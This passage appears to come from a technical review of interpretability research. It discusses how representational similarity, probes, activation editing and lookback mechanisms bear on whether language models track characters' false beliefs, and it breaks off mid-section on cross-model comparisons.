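Braun and colleagues divide the weights that solve a task into four classes, according to what else the weights minimise. In the table, "size" means the sum of squared entries. The last column shows what their formulas give for a network that receives the original two numbers for each story, ±3 for setting and ±1 for belief, and must output ±1 for each.

| Class | What the weights minimise besides training error | Similarity matrix | Belief's share of hidden variance |
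|---|---|---|---|
| General linear | nothing | almost arbitrary | anything above 0% and below 100% |
| Least-squares | size of the overall map $W_2W_1$ | almost arbitrary | anything above 0% and below 100% |
| Minimum representation-norm | size of the hidden states $W_1X$ plus size of $W_2$ | fixed by the training data | 50% |
| Minimum weight-norm | size of $W_1$ plus size of $W_2$ | fixed by the training data | 25% |

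General and least-squares solutions differ only in how they treat inputs absent from training, so both allow the same range of hidden states. In the two minimum-norm classes, the training data determine the hidden states up to a rotation or reflection, which doesn't change the distances between them. Braun and colleagues call the minimum-norm representations task-specific and the others task-agnostic.

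The two task-specific classes still differ. The minimum representation-norm solution depends on the required outputs, and since the outputs for setting and belief are equally large, each feature gets half the variance. The minimum weight-norm solution also depends on the inputs, where setting is three times as large as belief, so setting keeps part of that advantage.

Braun and colleagues also let networks drift at random among the solutions to a task and compared them as they drifted. If either network was task-agnostic, the RSA correlation rose and fell unpredictably, whether or not the two computed the same function. The correlation between task-specific networks was steady, but it stayed below 1 when the networks came from different classes of solution, even if they computed the same function. Using regression to predict one network's hidden states from another's was no more reliable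 for judging whether they computed the same function, because its success depended mostly on the class of solution. A linear decoder fitted to a network's hidden states at the start of the drift soon failed, although the network's own output never changed.

A task-specific geometry may also differ from a human one. Suppose the network must answer nine yes-or-no questions that depend only on the setting and one that depends on belief. In the minimum representation-norm class, a feature's share of the variance is proportional to the square root of the number of questions that depend on it, so setting gets 75% and belief 25%. All networks in this class would have identical distance matrices that place A closer to B than to C, but someone who sorts stories by belief would disagree with that ordering.

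### Which kinds of robustness constrain the distances

In these networks, the error depends only on the outputs, and the outputs depend only on the product $W_2W_1$. Every choice of $Q$ gives the same product and therefore the same error on old and new data, so low error on new data does not favour a sensible internal organisation.

Robustness to input noise fails to constrain the distances for the same reason. If random noise of variance $\sigma^2$ disturbs each input, Braun and colleagues show that the expected error rises by

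$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\lVert W_2W_1\rVert^2,$$

which again involves only the product. This favours least-squares solutions over other general ones, but the hidden states of least-squares solutions are almost arbitrary.

Noise in the weights themselves is different, because it acts on the two layers separately. Disturbances in the readout weights get multiplied by the hidden states, so large hidden states do more damage. Disturbances in the input weights get multiplied by the readout weights, so large readout weights do more damage. With the noise in the two layers suitably scaled, the expected error grows with

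$$\lVert W_1X\rVert^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert^2,$$

and this is exactly what the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise.

In the story example, suppose the network stores belief as $\pm a$ and reads it with weight $1/a$. Over the four stories, belief then adds $4a^2 + 1/a^2$ to this sum. That contribution is about 324 when $a = 9$, 5 when $a = 1$, and about 100 when $a = 0.1$. Its minimum is 4, at $a^2 = \tfrac12$. The calculation for setting is identical, so the two features have equal shares in that class. Robustness to weight noise therefore removes the freedom to rescale, but good generalisation and robustness to input noise cannot.

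Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, also favours small norms, so trained networks may be much less arbitrary than the general solutions. Braun and colleagues regard this as a bias of particular training methods rather than a general principle. Their analysis covers all solutions but does not establish which ones training reaches.

### Nonlinear networks and language models

Nobody has a complete description of the solutions for nonlinear networks, so Braun and colleagues used simulations. They trained a two-layer network to recognise handwritten digits. Its 1,024 hidden units were rectified linear, meaning they output zero when their input is negative. After training, the similarity matrix grouped images of the same digit together. The researchers then altered the weights until the hidden states for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, while the network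 still assigned every image in the training set to the same digit as before.

That experiment preserved only the network's choice of digit. Other changes preserve its exact outputs on the training data:

- multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number
- adding units whose outgoing weights are zero
- duplicating a unit and halving the outgoing weights of both copies
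- changing how the network responds to input directions that never occur in training

Using only such changes, the researchers could replace the grouping by digit with a matrix that no longer reflected the task. They then altered copies of eight trained networks and tested them with noise. Input noise harmed only the networks with the last kind of change. Weight noise harmed networks with the other three kinds, but duplication suffered least because the copies average out some of the noise. With almost no noise, none of the changes raised the error on test images. These results agree with the linear theory, but they come from small networks that the researchers altered on purpose.

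Language models have a similar freedom at their last step. If $f(x)$ is the final hidden state after text $x$, and $g(y)$ is the output vector for token $y$, then the probability of $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

Replacing $f$ with $Af$ and $g$ with $(A^{-1})^\top g$, for any invertible matrix $A$, leaves every inner product between $f$ and $g$ unchanged, and so every probability. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that ordinary angles and distances between a language model's hidden states depend on an arbitrary choice of parameters. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) had earlier asked what cosine similarity means in such a space, and proposed a different inner product for measuring similarity, in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*.

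Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, review a theorem about two models of this form that assign the same probability to every token after every text. If the vectors of one model span the whole space, an invertible linear map turns one model's final hidden states into the other's. Anything a linear readout can extract from one model's states, such as whether Maxi is mistaken, a linear readout can therefore also extract from the other's. But the map doesn't have to preserve distances, and may stretch the belief direction by a factor of 9.

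The theorem also requires exactly equal outputs. Nielsen and colleagues prove that two models' outputs can be arbitrarily close in average Kullback–Leibler divergence, the usual measure, while no linear map comes close to relating their hidden states. In their construction, both models give the highest probability to the same answer for each input, but they arrange the answers differently in space, so an answer's close neighbours in one model are far from it in the other. Lengthening the output vectors pushes the probability of the top answer towards 1 in both models. The models then differ only on answers with almost no probability, so their outputs converge while their hidden states stay as different as before. In a Maxi story, both models would give "the blue cupboard" a probability near 1 and differ only in which wrong answer came second.

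Similar differences can arise without deliberate construction. Nielsen and colleagues found substantially different representations in image classifiers that performed about equally well, apparently for the same reason. In their experiments with synthetic data, however, wider networks had more similar representations, so large models may differ less than the theorem allows. Task accuracy, which covers perhaps a few dozen questions, constrains representations much less than nearly equal probabilities on every text.

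### An extreme case

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) illustrate in *Representation biases* how little the structure of a system's internal representations can reveal about what it computes. Their example is homomorphic encryption, a method for calculating with encrypted data without decrypting it. Each step takes encrypted numbers and produces new ones, which would decrypt to the result of the same step in the ordinary calculation. A program that tracked what Maxi had seen could run entirely on encrypted numbers. Once its final output was decrypted, every answer would be correct, but the distances between its intermediate states would show no recognisable grouping by belief or anything else.

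Nobody suggests that language models use homomorphic encryption, which is too slow for many practical purposes. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such practical limits may help explain why trained systems often have simpler, more similar representations. A model that answers correctly could in principle organise stories internally in almost any way, so predicting how a real one does it requires knowing what training tends to produce.

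### Why training favours some features

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained a small four-layer network to output two features of a string of 32 zeros and ones. The easy feature was the value of one particular digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The network learned to output both without error, even on strings it had not seen in training.

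The researchers then found that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer and the hard one about 5%. The easy feature's share kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. When the researchers kept only the two directions of greatest variance, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but fell to chance on the hard one. Accuracy on the hard feature rose above chance only with at least four directions.

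Although the signal for the hard feature was small, the network used it to answer. Adding or subtracting a suitable vector flipped the network's answer about the hard feature for every string, without changing its answers about the easy feature unless the vector was extremely large. Flipping answers about the hard feature took a smaller change than flipping answers about the easy one. This matches the model with ±3 for setting and ±1 for belief, except that ordinary training produced it here.

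The order of learning explains part of the gap. Networks usually learn easy features first, and features learned earlier tend to take up more variance. Training the network on the hard feature before introducing the easy one narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The rest of the gap between easy and hard features has to do with the number of ways to compute a nonlinear feature. For example, the exclusive or of two digits is true when exactly one of them is 1. A network can compute it as "at least one, but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods need different intermediate results, and not all of the variance in those results counts towards the final feature. Lampinen and colleagues therefore measured the variance explained by every possible pattern of the four relevant digits. This change alone left a large gap between the easy and hard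 features. When they also trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance.

Features that occur less often also explain less variance. In another experiment, the network output two easy and two hard features, with one of each kind present in 50% of the examples and the other in 10%. The rare features explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty, although the network output all four perfectly. Part of this difference comes from frequency alone, because a yes-or-no feature has variance 0.25 when present in half the examples and 0.09 when present in a tenth. The rare feature would therefore explain less variance even if the network separated its two values as far as those of the common feature. The distance matrix is affected either way, because a rare feature distinguishes fewer pairs of examples.

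These tendencies have exceptions. In transformers, the networks behind current language models, simple features dominated near the output, as did features that came earlier in the model's answer. But in the part of the transformer that processes the input, features that depended on more of the text tended to be stronger. With artificial English sentences, grammatical structure dominated there. Near the output, the identity of a noun explained much more variance than whether it was singular or plural, probably because identity had many more possible values. In one kind of image network, shape dominated although it was the hardest feature to learn, but this changed when the images contained several objects. All the networks were small and the data artificial, so the exact proportions are unlikely to carry over to large language models.

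### What this does to RSA

When easy features dominate representations, RSA can be misleading about which networks compute the same things. *Representation biases* compares networks that output both an easy and a hard feature with networks that output only one. The two-feature networks looked very similar to the easy-only networks and very different from the hard-only networks. The hard-only networks did not even look particularly similar to one another, though they had all learned the same task.

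In a second comparison, each network computed several features. Networks that computed only hard features matched each other less well than they matched networks that computed easy features of the same inputs. If a researcher used the agreement among the hard-feature networks as a noise ceiling, the easy-feature networks would exceed it, even though they could not do the hard task at all. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann had found the same kind of distortion in 2024 with both ordinary and cosine distances.

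Giving every direction in the hidden space equal weight would not solve the problem. In the network with one easy and one hard feature, at most two directions can affect the output, but equal weighting would count each of the others as heavily as the hard feature. The two-number model is unusual in avoiding this problem, because both of its numbers are meaningful.

### A hypothesis about belief stories

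These findings suggest that a language model's hidden states may record what each character in a story believes, while wording and setting determine most of the distances between stories. None of the experiments tested this hypothesis. Wording and setting are easy features because words like "cupboard" appear in the text. They are also common, since nearly every text has a topic but few depend on a character's mistake about where something is.

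A character's belief usually takes more work to compute. With two cupboards, Maxi is mistaken if the chocolate is not in the one where he last saw it, which is an exclusive or of the two locations. A model could compute this by comparing the locations, or by checking whether the chocolate moved while Maxi was away. Two models using these different methods would both answer correctly, but their intermediate results could still make their hidden states differ. The difficulty depends on the story, though. If words for leaving occur only in the false-belief stories, belief becomes an easy feature too.

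The small networks differ from language models in an important way. Lampinen and colleagues gave their easy and hard features equal roles, with one output for each. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and in a kitchen story the setting helps to predict many tokens, while Maxi's false belief helps with only a few. This is closer to the network with nine questions about setting for each one about belief. A large share for setting could then be what the training task requires, so calling it a bias would be odd.

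Transformers can also reorganise their representations to suit the context, which Lampinen and colleagues leave for future work. An instruction before the story to attend to what the characters believe might therefore increase belief's share. Stating the belief outright ("Maxi thinks it is still in the blue cupboard") might also increase it, because the model would not have to infer the belief. If the share is small because belief is difficult to infer, stories with such a sentence should separate more by belief than stories without one. A fair test would add an equally long sentence about something else to the other stories, since any extra sentence changes the wording.

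The hypothesis concerns only activation distances. Even if setting accounts for most of the variance in a model's hidden states, the model could still group stories by belief when asked which two belong together, because that choice is an answer and can depend on a feature that accounts for very little of the variance.

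## What happens inside a model that answers a false-belief question

There are two possible explanations for a language model that answers correctly about Maxi yet groups his story with other kitchen stories. The low-weight explanation is that the model may work out what Maxi believes but store the result in a part of its hidden states that hardly affects the distances between stories, as the small networks in the previous section did with their hard features. The other is that it may never work out the belief, and reach "the blue cupboard" by a shortcut, a simpler rule that gives the right answer for the usual stories. In that case, its hidden states could not group stories by belief, because they would not contain that information.

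### Telling a belief from a shortcut

A researcher can expose a shortcut by changing the story. The table shows which cupboard three rules would name in four versions of the Maxi story. The rule in the top row is always correct.

| Rule | Maxi leaves | Maxi watches | Maxi leaves, but his mother phones to tell him | Maxi leaves, but the doors are glass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what Maxi knows | blue | green | green | green |
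| Name the cupboard that holds the chocolate | green | green | green | green |
| If Maxi leaves, name the first cupboard, otherwise the second | blue | green | blue | blue |

The rule about leaving gets both usual stories right and both altered ones wrong. The rule that names the chocolate's real location gets both altered stories right but only one of the usual ones. A good test therefore needs all four stories. Even then, a longer rule could pass the test by listing phone calls and glass doors as exceptions, and as the list grows, there is no obvious point at which the rule stops being a shortcut.

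Hidden states provide evidence about how a model reaches its answers that the answers alone cannot. If a probe (a simple classifier trained on hidden states) can identify Maxi's belief from them, the model has probably computed that belief. If changing the part of the hidden states that encodes the belief changes the answer in the predicted way, the model also uses it. The low-weight explanation requires both results, and the belief must also contribute little to the distances between stories.

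### Reading beliefs with probes

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) trained probes on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model. They used stories from BigToM, a collection of theory-of-mind questions built from templates. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. They gave the model the story followed by a statement about the pitcher. They trained one set of probes to predict whether the statement was true, and another to predict whether Noor would think it was true.

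| Statement | Noor sees the swap | Noor does not see the swap |
|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | true, and Noor thinks it true | true, but Noor thinks it false |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | false, and Noor thinks it false | false, but Noor thinks it true |

Each probe took the numbers $x$ that one attention head produced at the last token and computed

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w \cdot x + b),$$

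where $w$ and $b$ are learned and $\sigma$ squeezes the result into a probability between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues trained a separate probe for every head in every layer.

A linear probe could predict whether the statement was true from many of the heads. For most heads, it did no better than chance at predicting what Noor would think, but for a group in the middle layers it reached over 80% accuracy on validation data. Noor's opinion depends on an exclusive or: she thinks the statement is true if it is true and she saw the swap, or if it is false and she did not. Because a linear probe can only add up evidence, it could get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%, if a head carried these two facts separately. The higher accuracy is why the model seems to have combined the facts before the probe read them, though picking the best of so many heads somewhat inflates the top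 score.

When asked directly, Mistral answered correctly for 95% of the true-belief stories but only 33% of the false-belief ones. In 64% of the pairs, it got only the true-belief story right. Its hidden states therefore held information about Noor's belief that it did not use in its answers. Das and colleagues report the reverse gap, correct answers with incorrect grouping.

Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2024), in *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations*, extended this work to 12 models from the Pythia and Llama-2 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They read the complete hidden state at the last token instead of single heads. Accuracy in reading the character's belief was about 80% for Llama-2-13B and about 60% for Pythia-12B, which was trained on far less data. Further training for conversation raised this accuracy by up to 29 percentage points in Llama-2-7B but made little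 difference in the 70B model.

The truth of the statement was much easier to read. Even the smallest Pythia model, with 70 million parameters, reached 95%. Such a small model is unlikely to follow the plot that well. In stories like Noor's, the true statement names the milk that went into the pitcher last, so a model could score well by registering the order in which the milks appear. The high score for reality may therefore come partly from a surface cue.

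Bortoletto and colleagues checked for spurious patterns by training probes on shuffled labels, which performed at chance. This shows that the original probes did not succeed merely because they had thousands of adjustable weights. It does not rule out surface cues in the stories, since shuffling breaks the labels' link with those cues as well as with beliefs. The exclusive or is a better safeguard, because the correct label cannot be predicted from the words "does not see" alone. After those words, one statement is true according to Noor and the other is false.

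The researchers also varied the prompt in four ways:

- adding ten random tokens before the statement
- adding an irrelevant statement from another story
- specifying that the statement refers to the end of the story
- stating the character's initial belief outright

In the Llama-2 models, only the last change raised accuracy on the character's belief. The others generally lowered it, even the one about timing, which should have removed an ambiguity. Accuracy on reality stayed at about 95% or higher. A drop after an irrelevant statement is not very surprising, since the hidden state at the last token has to reflect that statement too. But ten random tokens don't change what anyone believes, so a representation they disturb is not very stable.

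Bortoletto and colleagues report a result that bears on the low-weight explanation. They reduced the hidden states to their 2, 10, 100 or 1,000 directions of greatest variance, then retrained the probes. They could generally recover most of the original accuracy from a reduced set, which would have been impossible if belief lay only in the directions with the least variance. So belief is probably not confined to such low-variance directions as the hard feature in the small networks, which disappeared when only two directions were kept. Belief could still have little weight, because a hundred directions can include many that each account for a fraction of one per cent of the variance.

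Using these probes to explain how a model groups stories has a more basic problem. The probes read the hidden state after a statement about the pitcher, and the model may represent Noor's belief only in response to that statement. If a researcher compares stories using the hidden states of the story's own tokens, which later text cannot change, the probes don't show that those states represent any belief.

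### Changing the answer by editing activations

A probe can succeed on information that the model does not use, so Zhu and colleagues also changed the activations. They selected the attention heads with the most accurate probes and pushed their outputs in a chosen direction while the model answered. Pushing in a random direction or towards "the character thinks this is true" changed little. The most effective direction combined "the character thinks this is true" with "this is false", as in a false belief.

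This raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief stories from 33% to 66% but lowered its accuracy on true-belief stories by 10 points. Mistral answered both stories in a pair correctly 58% of the time, up from 31%, so most of the gain came from better distinguishing the two situations.

The same method worked less well on DeepSeek-7B, another small model. Accuracy on false-belief stories rose from 47% to 74%, but the share of pairs with both answers right rose only from 37% to 38%. With a random push, that share was 40%. Nearly all of the gain therefore came from pairs in which the model now got the true-belief story wrong. The edit mostly made DeepSeek more likely to name the original contents, regardless of what the character had seen.

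The directions also had some effect on other tasks. Using a direction found from questions about belief raised Mistral's accuracy on false-belief questions about what the character would do next from 30% to 40%. Zhu and colleagues also found that the words that most influenced these directions were those for the character's desire and first action, the swap, and whether the character saw it, which are the parts of the story that a belief should depend on.

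Bortoletto and colleagues used a simpler edit that requires no probes. For each layer they computed the vector

$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[a(p_i, c_i^{+}) - a(p_i, c_i^{-})\right],$$

where $a$ is the hidden state, $p_i$ a story, $c_i^{+}$ its correct completion and $c_i^{-}$ its incorrect one. They then added a multiple of $v$ to the hidden states of the text that followed the prompt. In Llama-2-13b-chat, the share of pairs with both answers right rose from 47% to 91%. In Llama-2-70b it rose from 78% to 95%.

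They interpret the vector as a direction for taking another person's perspective, but it seems to do more than that. In Llama-2-13b, accuracy on true-belief stories also rose, from 52% to 85%. In those stories the character's view and reality lead to the same answer, so a change of perspective cannot explain the gain. The vector points from wrong answers to right ones, so it may partly strengthen a general ability to choose sensibly between two options. Some models had plenty of room to improve at this. Before the edit, Llama-2-7b scored exactly 44% on true-belief stories, false-belief stories and complete pairs in all three tasks, which suggests that its choices hardly depended on the story.

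Li, Shi and Deng (2026) moved from short stories to dialogue in *CoSToM*, testing models from the Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 families on benchmarks involving negotiation and persuasion. They used causal tracing, which locates the layers where a change affects the output, to find the layers most relevant to theory of mind, and then edited activations in those layers. They report that the edits improved social reasoning and conversation. Before the edits, they say, models that did well on standard benchmarks often failed in these more complex situations and relied on elaborate prompts. This fits the idea that models have knowledge they don't reliably use. But an edit that improves behaviour does not show that an unedited model gets its right answers the same way.

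### Looking back for the answer

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced an answer from the words of the story to the output. Their main model was the 80-layer Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, set in a restaurant, Bob fills an opaque bottle with beer, then Carla fills an opaque cup with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what Carla believes the cup contains, or answer "unknown" if she has no way of knowing.

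The model uses a mechanism that Prakash and colleagues call a lookback. It labels a piece of information when it first appears, keeps one copy of the label beside the information (the address), and sends another copy to the place where the model will need it (the pointer). When the pointer matches the address, an attention head fetches what is stored there. In the restaurant story this takes five steps:

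1. In layers 20 to 34, the hidden states for the characters and containers carry ordering labels. Bob is the first character and Carla the second, while the bottle is the first container and the cup the second.
2. By layers 33 to 38, the hidden state for "coffee" contains copies of the labels for Carla and the cup, along with a label of its own, "second drink". This binds the three together.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, copies of their labels travel to the last token of the prompt, which is the colon after "Answer". They are in place by layer 34.
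4. The copies at the colon match those stored at "coffee", so the model fetches the label "second drink". The colon's hidden state carries this label from layer 34 to layer 52.
5. Between layers 52 and 56, a second lookback uses that label to fetch the word "coffee", which becomes the output.

The matching relies on the ordinary workings of attention. If $r_t$ is the hidden state of the later token and $r_s$ that of an earlier one, the attention that the later token gives to the earlier one is proportional to

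$$\exp\left(\frac{(W_Q r_t)\cdot(W_K r_s)}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned matrices and $d$ is the size of the vectors they produce. The pointer is in $r_t$ and the address in $r_s$. When they carry the same label, the inner product is large and the later token draws on the earlier one.

The best evidence comes from copying a hidden state from one story into another. In the original story, Carla comes second and has coffee. In the other story, Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, then Bob fills his bottle with water. Asked about Carla's cup in this other story, the model would answer "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the colon's hidden state from this run into the run on the original story. When they copied it after layer 56, the model answered "tea", as one would expect if the hidden state held the word itself. When they copied it between layers 34 and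 52, the model answered "beer", which is the first drink in the original story.

The model answers "beer", which is wrong in both stories, because the copied hidden state held the label "first drink" and the first drink in the original story is beer. A model that had only learned to associate Carla with a particular drink, or that carried the word "tea" forward from the start, would not produce this answer. The researchers tested 80 such pairs, and both effects appeared consistently in the expected layers.

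Another lookback handles who can see whom. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model forms a label for this relation in layers 10 to 23. Between layers 24 and 31, later tokens use the label to retrieve information about the person observed. It is uncertain exactly what they retrieve, but Prakash and colleagues suspect it is Carla's ordering label, which would let the model retrieve Carla's drink when asked about Bob.

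Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct showed the same pattern. Of the 15 models tested, only these three scored above 80% both with and without the sentences about who can see whom. The swapping experiments used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so the findings describe successful answers from capable models. With three characters instead of two, none of the three models could consistently handle who sees whom.

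### How much of this is about belief

The restaurant stories contain no false beliefs. Nothing moves after a character has seen it, so each character either knows what a container holds or has no idea. The right answer is always the real contents or "unknown". The prompt also includes the rule that characters form beliefs only about actions they perform or can observe. A model can do well by combining that rule with a record of who did what.

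For false beliefs, the evidence comes from a smaller set of experiments on BigToM stories like Noor's. Swapping hidden states between true-belief and false-belief stories made the model change its answer to the other milk, at layers broadly similar to those in the restaurant stories. Prakash and colleagues call these results preliminary because the BigToM stories don't allow all the necessary swaps. They also found that the model used different directions in its hidden states for the same kind of information in the two sets of stories. The mechanism may be general, but a probe or an edit developed on one set might not work on another.

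The lookback also suggests a variation on the low-weight explanation. The model stores the information it needs for an answer while it reads, then combines it when the question arrives. If it does this with the Maxi story, the hidden states for the story may record who was where and what moved, but not that Maxi is mistaken. They would then group stories by setting because they don't yet represent the belief. A researcher could test this by comparing distances between the same stories before and after a question about belief.

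Measuring after the question creates another problem, because between layers 34 and 52 the last token carries labels such as "first" and "second". The correct answer is the first place mentioned in the usual false-belief story and the second in the true-belief version, so distances at those layers could appear to group stories by belief when they reflect only the order of the possible answers. To separate the two, some stories should mention the new location before the old one.

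These labels occupy few dimensions. In an earlier version of the work, Prakash and colleagues could produce the effects by swapping only 9 to 167 of the 8,192 dimensions in the model's hidden states, depending on the step. This is consistent with the labels having low weight but does not establish it, because a few dimensions can account for a lot of variance if their values differ enough between stories. Nobody reported how much variance these dimensions account for.

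### Beliefs, photographs and irony

Binding people to objects is useful well beyond stories about minds, and other parts of the process may be just as general. Sahin's undergraduate thesis found attention heads that respond to both outdated beliefs and outdated photographs in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, one of the three models Prakash and colleagues had examined. The prompts varied a character's belief, the state of the world and the correct answer separately. This matters because the belief and the answer always coincide in a single false-belief story, so activity that follows one also follows the other.

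Sahin used RSA to look for the property that a group of heads reflects, then used causal interventions to test whether the answer depends on those heads. The heads that detected a mismatch with reality were in the middle layers, and a different group in later layers retrieved the answer word. The two groups had separate effects but worked together.

According to Sahin, this counts against the idea that the model has machinery dedicated to minds, and against the idea that it has memorised the usual stories. The later heads fit well with the final lookback, which also retrieves a word. The middle-layer heads have no obvious counterpart in the restaurant stories, but those stories never put a belief in conflict with reality, so such heads had nothing to detect. Sahin combines RSA with interventions, which is a good example for research on grouping because a distance matrix alone cannot show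 whether the model uses the structure in it.

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues tested whether 20 models use the same mechanisms for theory of mind and for pragmatic reasoning, which is working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words, as in irony. Using a method from brain research, they compared each model's activity during stories that require thinking about minds with its activity during stories that do not, and selected the units that differed most, up to 1% of the model. They then set those units to zero and measured which abilities the model lost.

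Zeroing the selected units lowered accuracy on both kinds of task, by 0.25 for theory of mind and 0.30 for pragmatic reasoning on the scale of the statistical analysis. However, the drops were 0.06 and 0.07 larger than those from zeroing an equal number of the least responsive units, differences that are statistically credible but small. The harm to pragmatic reasoning was also not credibly greater than the harm to general language skills.

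Zeroing the units damaged entity tracking (keeping track of what is where) about as much as it damaged theory of mind. Tsvilodub and colleagues suggest that theory of mind and pragmatic reasoning may both rely on entity tracking, as one would expect if models answer belief questions through lookbacks. Puzzlingly, zeroing the units selected with stories about irony and deceit had no specific effect on either kind of task. The evidence for shared mechanisms came mainly from stories about false beliefs and economic games.

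Their false-belief set used photographs and outdated timetables as a comparison, whereas Sahin found heads that treat beliefs and photographs alike. The two results are compatible. Selecting units that respond differently to beliefs and photographs leaves out any unit that responds equally to both, even if the model needs it for both. The selected units may also be responding to the topic, since one set of stories is about people and the other about printed schedules. The game stories avoid this problem because the researchers used the same story twice, asking once about a player's belief and once about the amount of money she ends up with.

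### Signs of shortcuts

The classic example of a shortcut is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people watching. BigToM's paired stories can expose one simple shortcut, assuming that characters know whatever is true. A model that always did this would score 100% on true-belief stories and 0% on false-belief ones. The table below shows results that Zhu and colleagues list for several models from 2023, with accuracy on true-belief stories first in each cell and accuracy on false-belief stories second. Chance is 50%.

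| Model | What does she believe? | What will she do? | What did she believe, given what she did? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95%, 33% | 92%, 30% | 91%, 22% |
| GPT-3.5 | 81%, 69% | 97%, 19% | 55%, 45% |
| Claude-2 | 88%, 75% | 95%, 36% | 75%, 50% |
| GPT-4 | 99%, 98% | 98%, 81% | 86%, 53% |

GPT-3.5's scores on questions about actions were close to what the shortcut would give, though the model did better when asked about the belief itself. GPT-4 clearly did not use that shortcut in the first column. But a model could get a perfect score there with a different shortcut, by naming the original contents if the story says that she "does not see" the change and the new contents otherwise. The last column removes that cue, so the model has to infer what she saw from her behaviour. GPT-4's accuracy on false beliefs fell to near chance there, perhaps because it had relied on the explicit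 sentence. But reasoning backwards from an action is also harder, which may explain the drop too.

Generating stories from lists of names and objects rules out memorised answers but not a memorised template. The restaurant stories draw on 103 names, 21 containers and 23 contents. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 72% on stories without information about who can see whom, and 31% on stories with it. If the four possible questions about each story were equally common, a model that always named the real contents would get at least half of them right, because each character always knows what is in her own container. The 8B model's 31% is below that, so it was not consistently naming the real contents. Its poor score could come from confusion or from trouble with the required answers. Training Qwen2.5-14B to follow instructions raised its score on stories with visibility information from 43% to 91%.

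In 2023, Tomer Ullman reported that models failed standard tests after trivial changes, and the transparent-cupboard test mentioned earlier is another example of this approach. Such failures show that a model's method has limits, but the model may still have worked out the character's belief in the original story and misunderstood the glass doors in the altered one.

A model can also answer correctly without human-like reasoning. For the restaurant stories in which nobody sees anyone else, it only needs to check whether the character and the container belong to the same event. The same check would work equally well on a list of boxes and the labels on their lids. Tsvilodub and colleagues point out that people may also use simple heuristics instead of reasoning explicitly about minds. If people and a model used the same heuristic, the model could match human groupings closely without either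 of them inferring what a character believes.

### Which explanation fits which models

Shortcuts based on memorised answers or single words poorly explain how Llama-3-70B, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B succeed on simple stories. The answer "beer" in the swapping experiment is hard to explain without an organised procedure that tracks characters, containers and contents. Sahin's result on false beliefs in Qwen2.5-14B supports the same conclusion, but it comes from one student's work on one model. Neither study rules out procedures that would fail in longer stories, and the failure with three characters suggests that such limits exist.

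Mistral-7B, one of the smaller and older models, often answered according to reality rather than the character's belief, even though some of its attention heads contained information about that belief. There is less need for either explanation of correct answers in models like this, because many of their answers are wrong. They do show that a model can represent a character's belief in its activations without using it to answer.

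The claim that belief has low weight remains mostly an inference. No study here measured how much a character's belief contributes to the distances between stories in a model that also answers correctly. Probe results on reduced hidden states make an extremely small contribution unlikely in Llama-2, and the lookback results raise the possibility that larger models don't compute the belief until asked about it. Das and colleagues' abstract doesn't specify which version of LLaMA they used in the triplet study, and none of the hidden-state experiments included DeepSeek R1, which was also in that study. It is therefore too early to say which explanation applies to the gap they report.

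## How alignment and accuracy vary across models

A study of a few models can find correct answers alongside odd groupings, but establishing whether accuracy and alignment usually go together requires comparing many models of differing ability. Two such comparisons used object names and other single words instead of stories, so they provide only indirect evidence about belief.

### Seventy-seven models and 128 objects

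Studdiford and colleagues tested 77 open models with 100 million to 42 billion parameters. For each model, they built a map from 35,000 prompted choices about 128 everyday objects and used Procrustes R² to compare it with the human THINGS map. Scores ranged from 0.03 for GPT-J-6B, a 2021 model, to 0.49 for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

These scores should be compared with the score of an unrelated map, which is above zero because Procrustes analysis allows any rotation in 30 dimensions. By a rough calculation, two random maps of 128 objects would get an R² of about 0.16 if the objects were equally spread out in every dimension, and less if a few dimensions dominated. In the published ranking of 75 models, 21 score below 0.16, so some of them may have answered almost at random.

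The top 17 models in the ranking all score between 0.41 and 0.49, although some have ten times as many parameters as others. The human participants saw photographs while the models received words, which may keep even a very good model's score well below 1.

Studdiford and colleagues then correlated R² with scores on six standard benchmarks, for the models with published scores. One of these, IFEval, tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. A model must also follow instructions when it is prompted to make similarity choices, so the last column of the table estimates how much of each correlation remains among models with equal IFEval scores.

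| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with alignment | With IFEval held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigBenchHard | varied puzzles in language and reasoning | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| MMLU | exam questions in many subjects | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| IFEval | following checkable instructions | 0.68 | – |
| Math | mathematics problems | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| GPQA | graduate-level science | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| MuSR | reasoning about long stories | 0.36 | 0.46 |

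The last column comes from the usual formula for a partial correlation, applied to the correlations that Studdiford and colleagues published:

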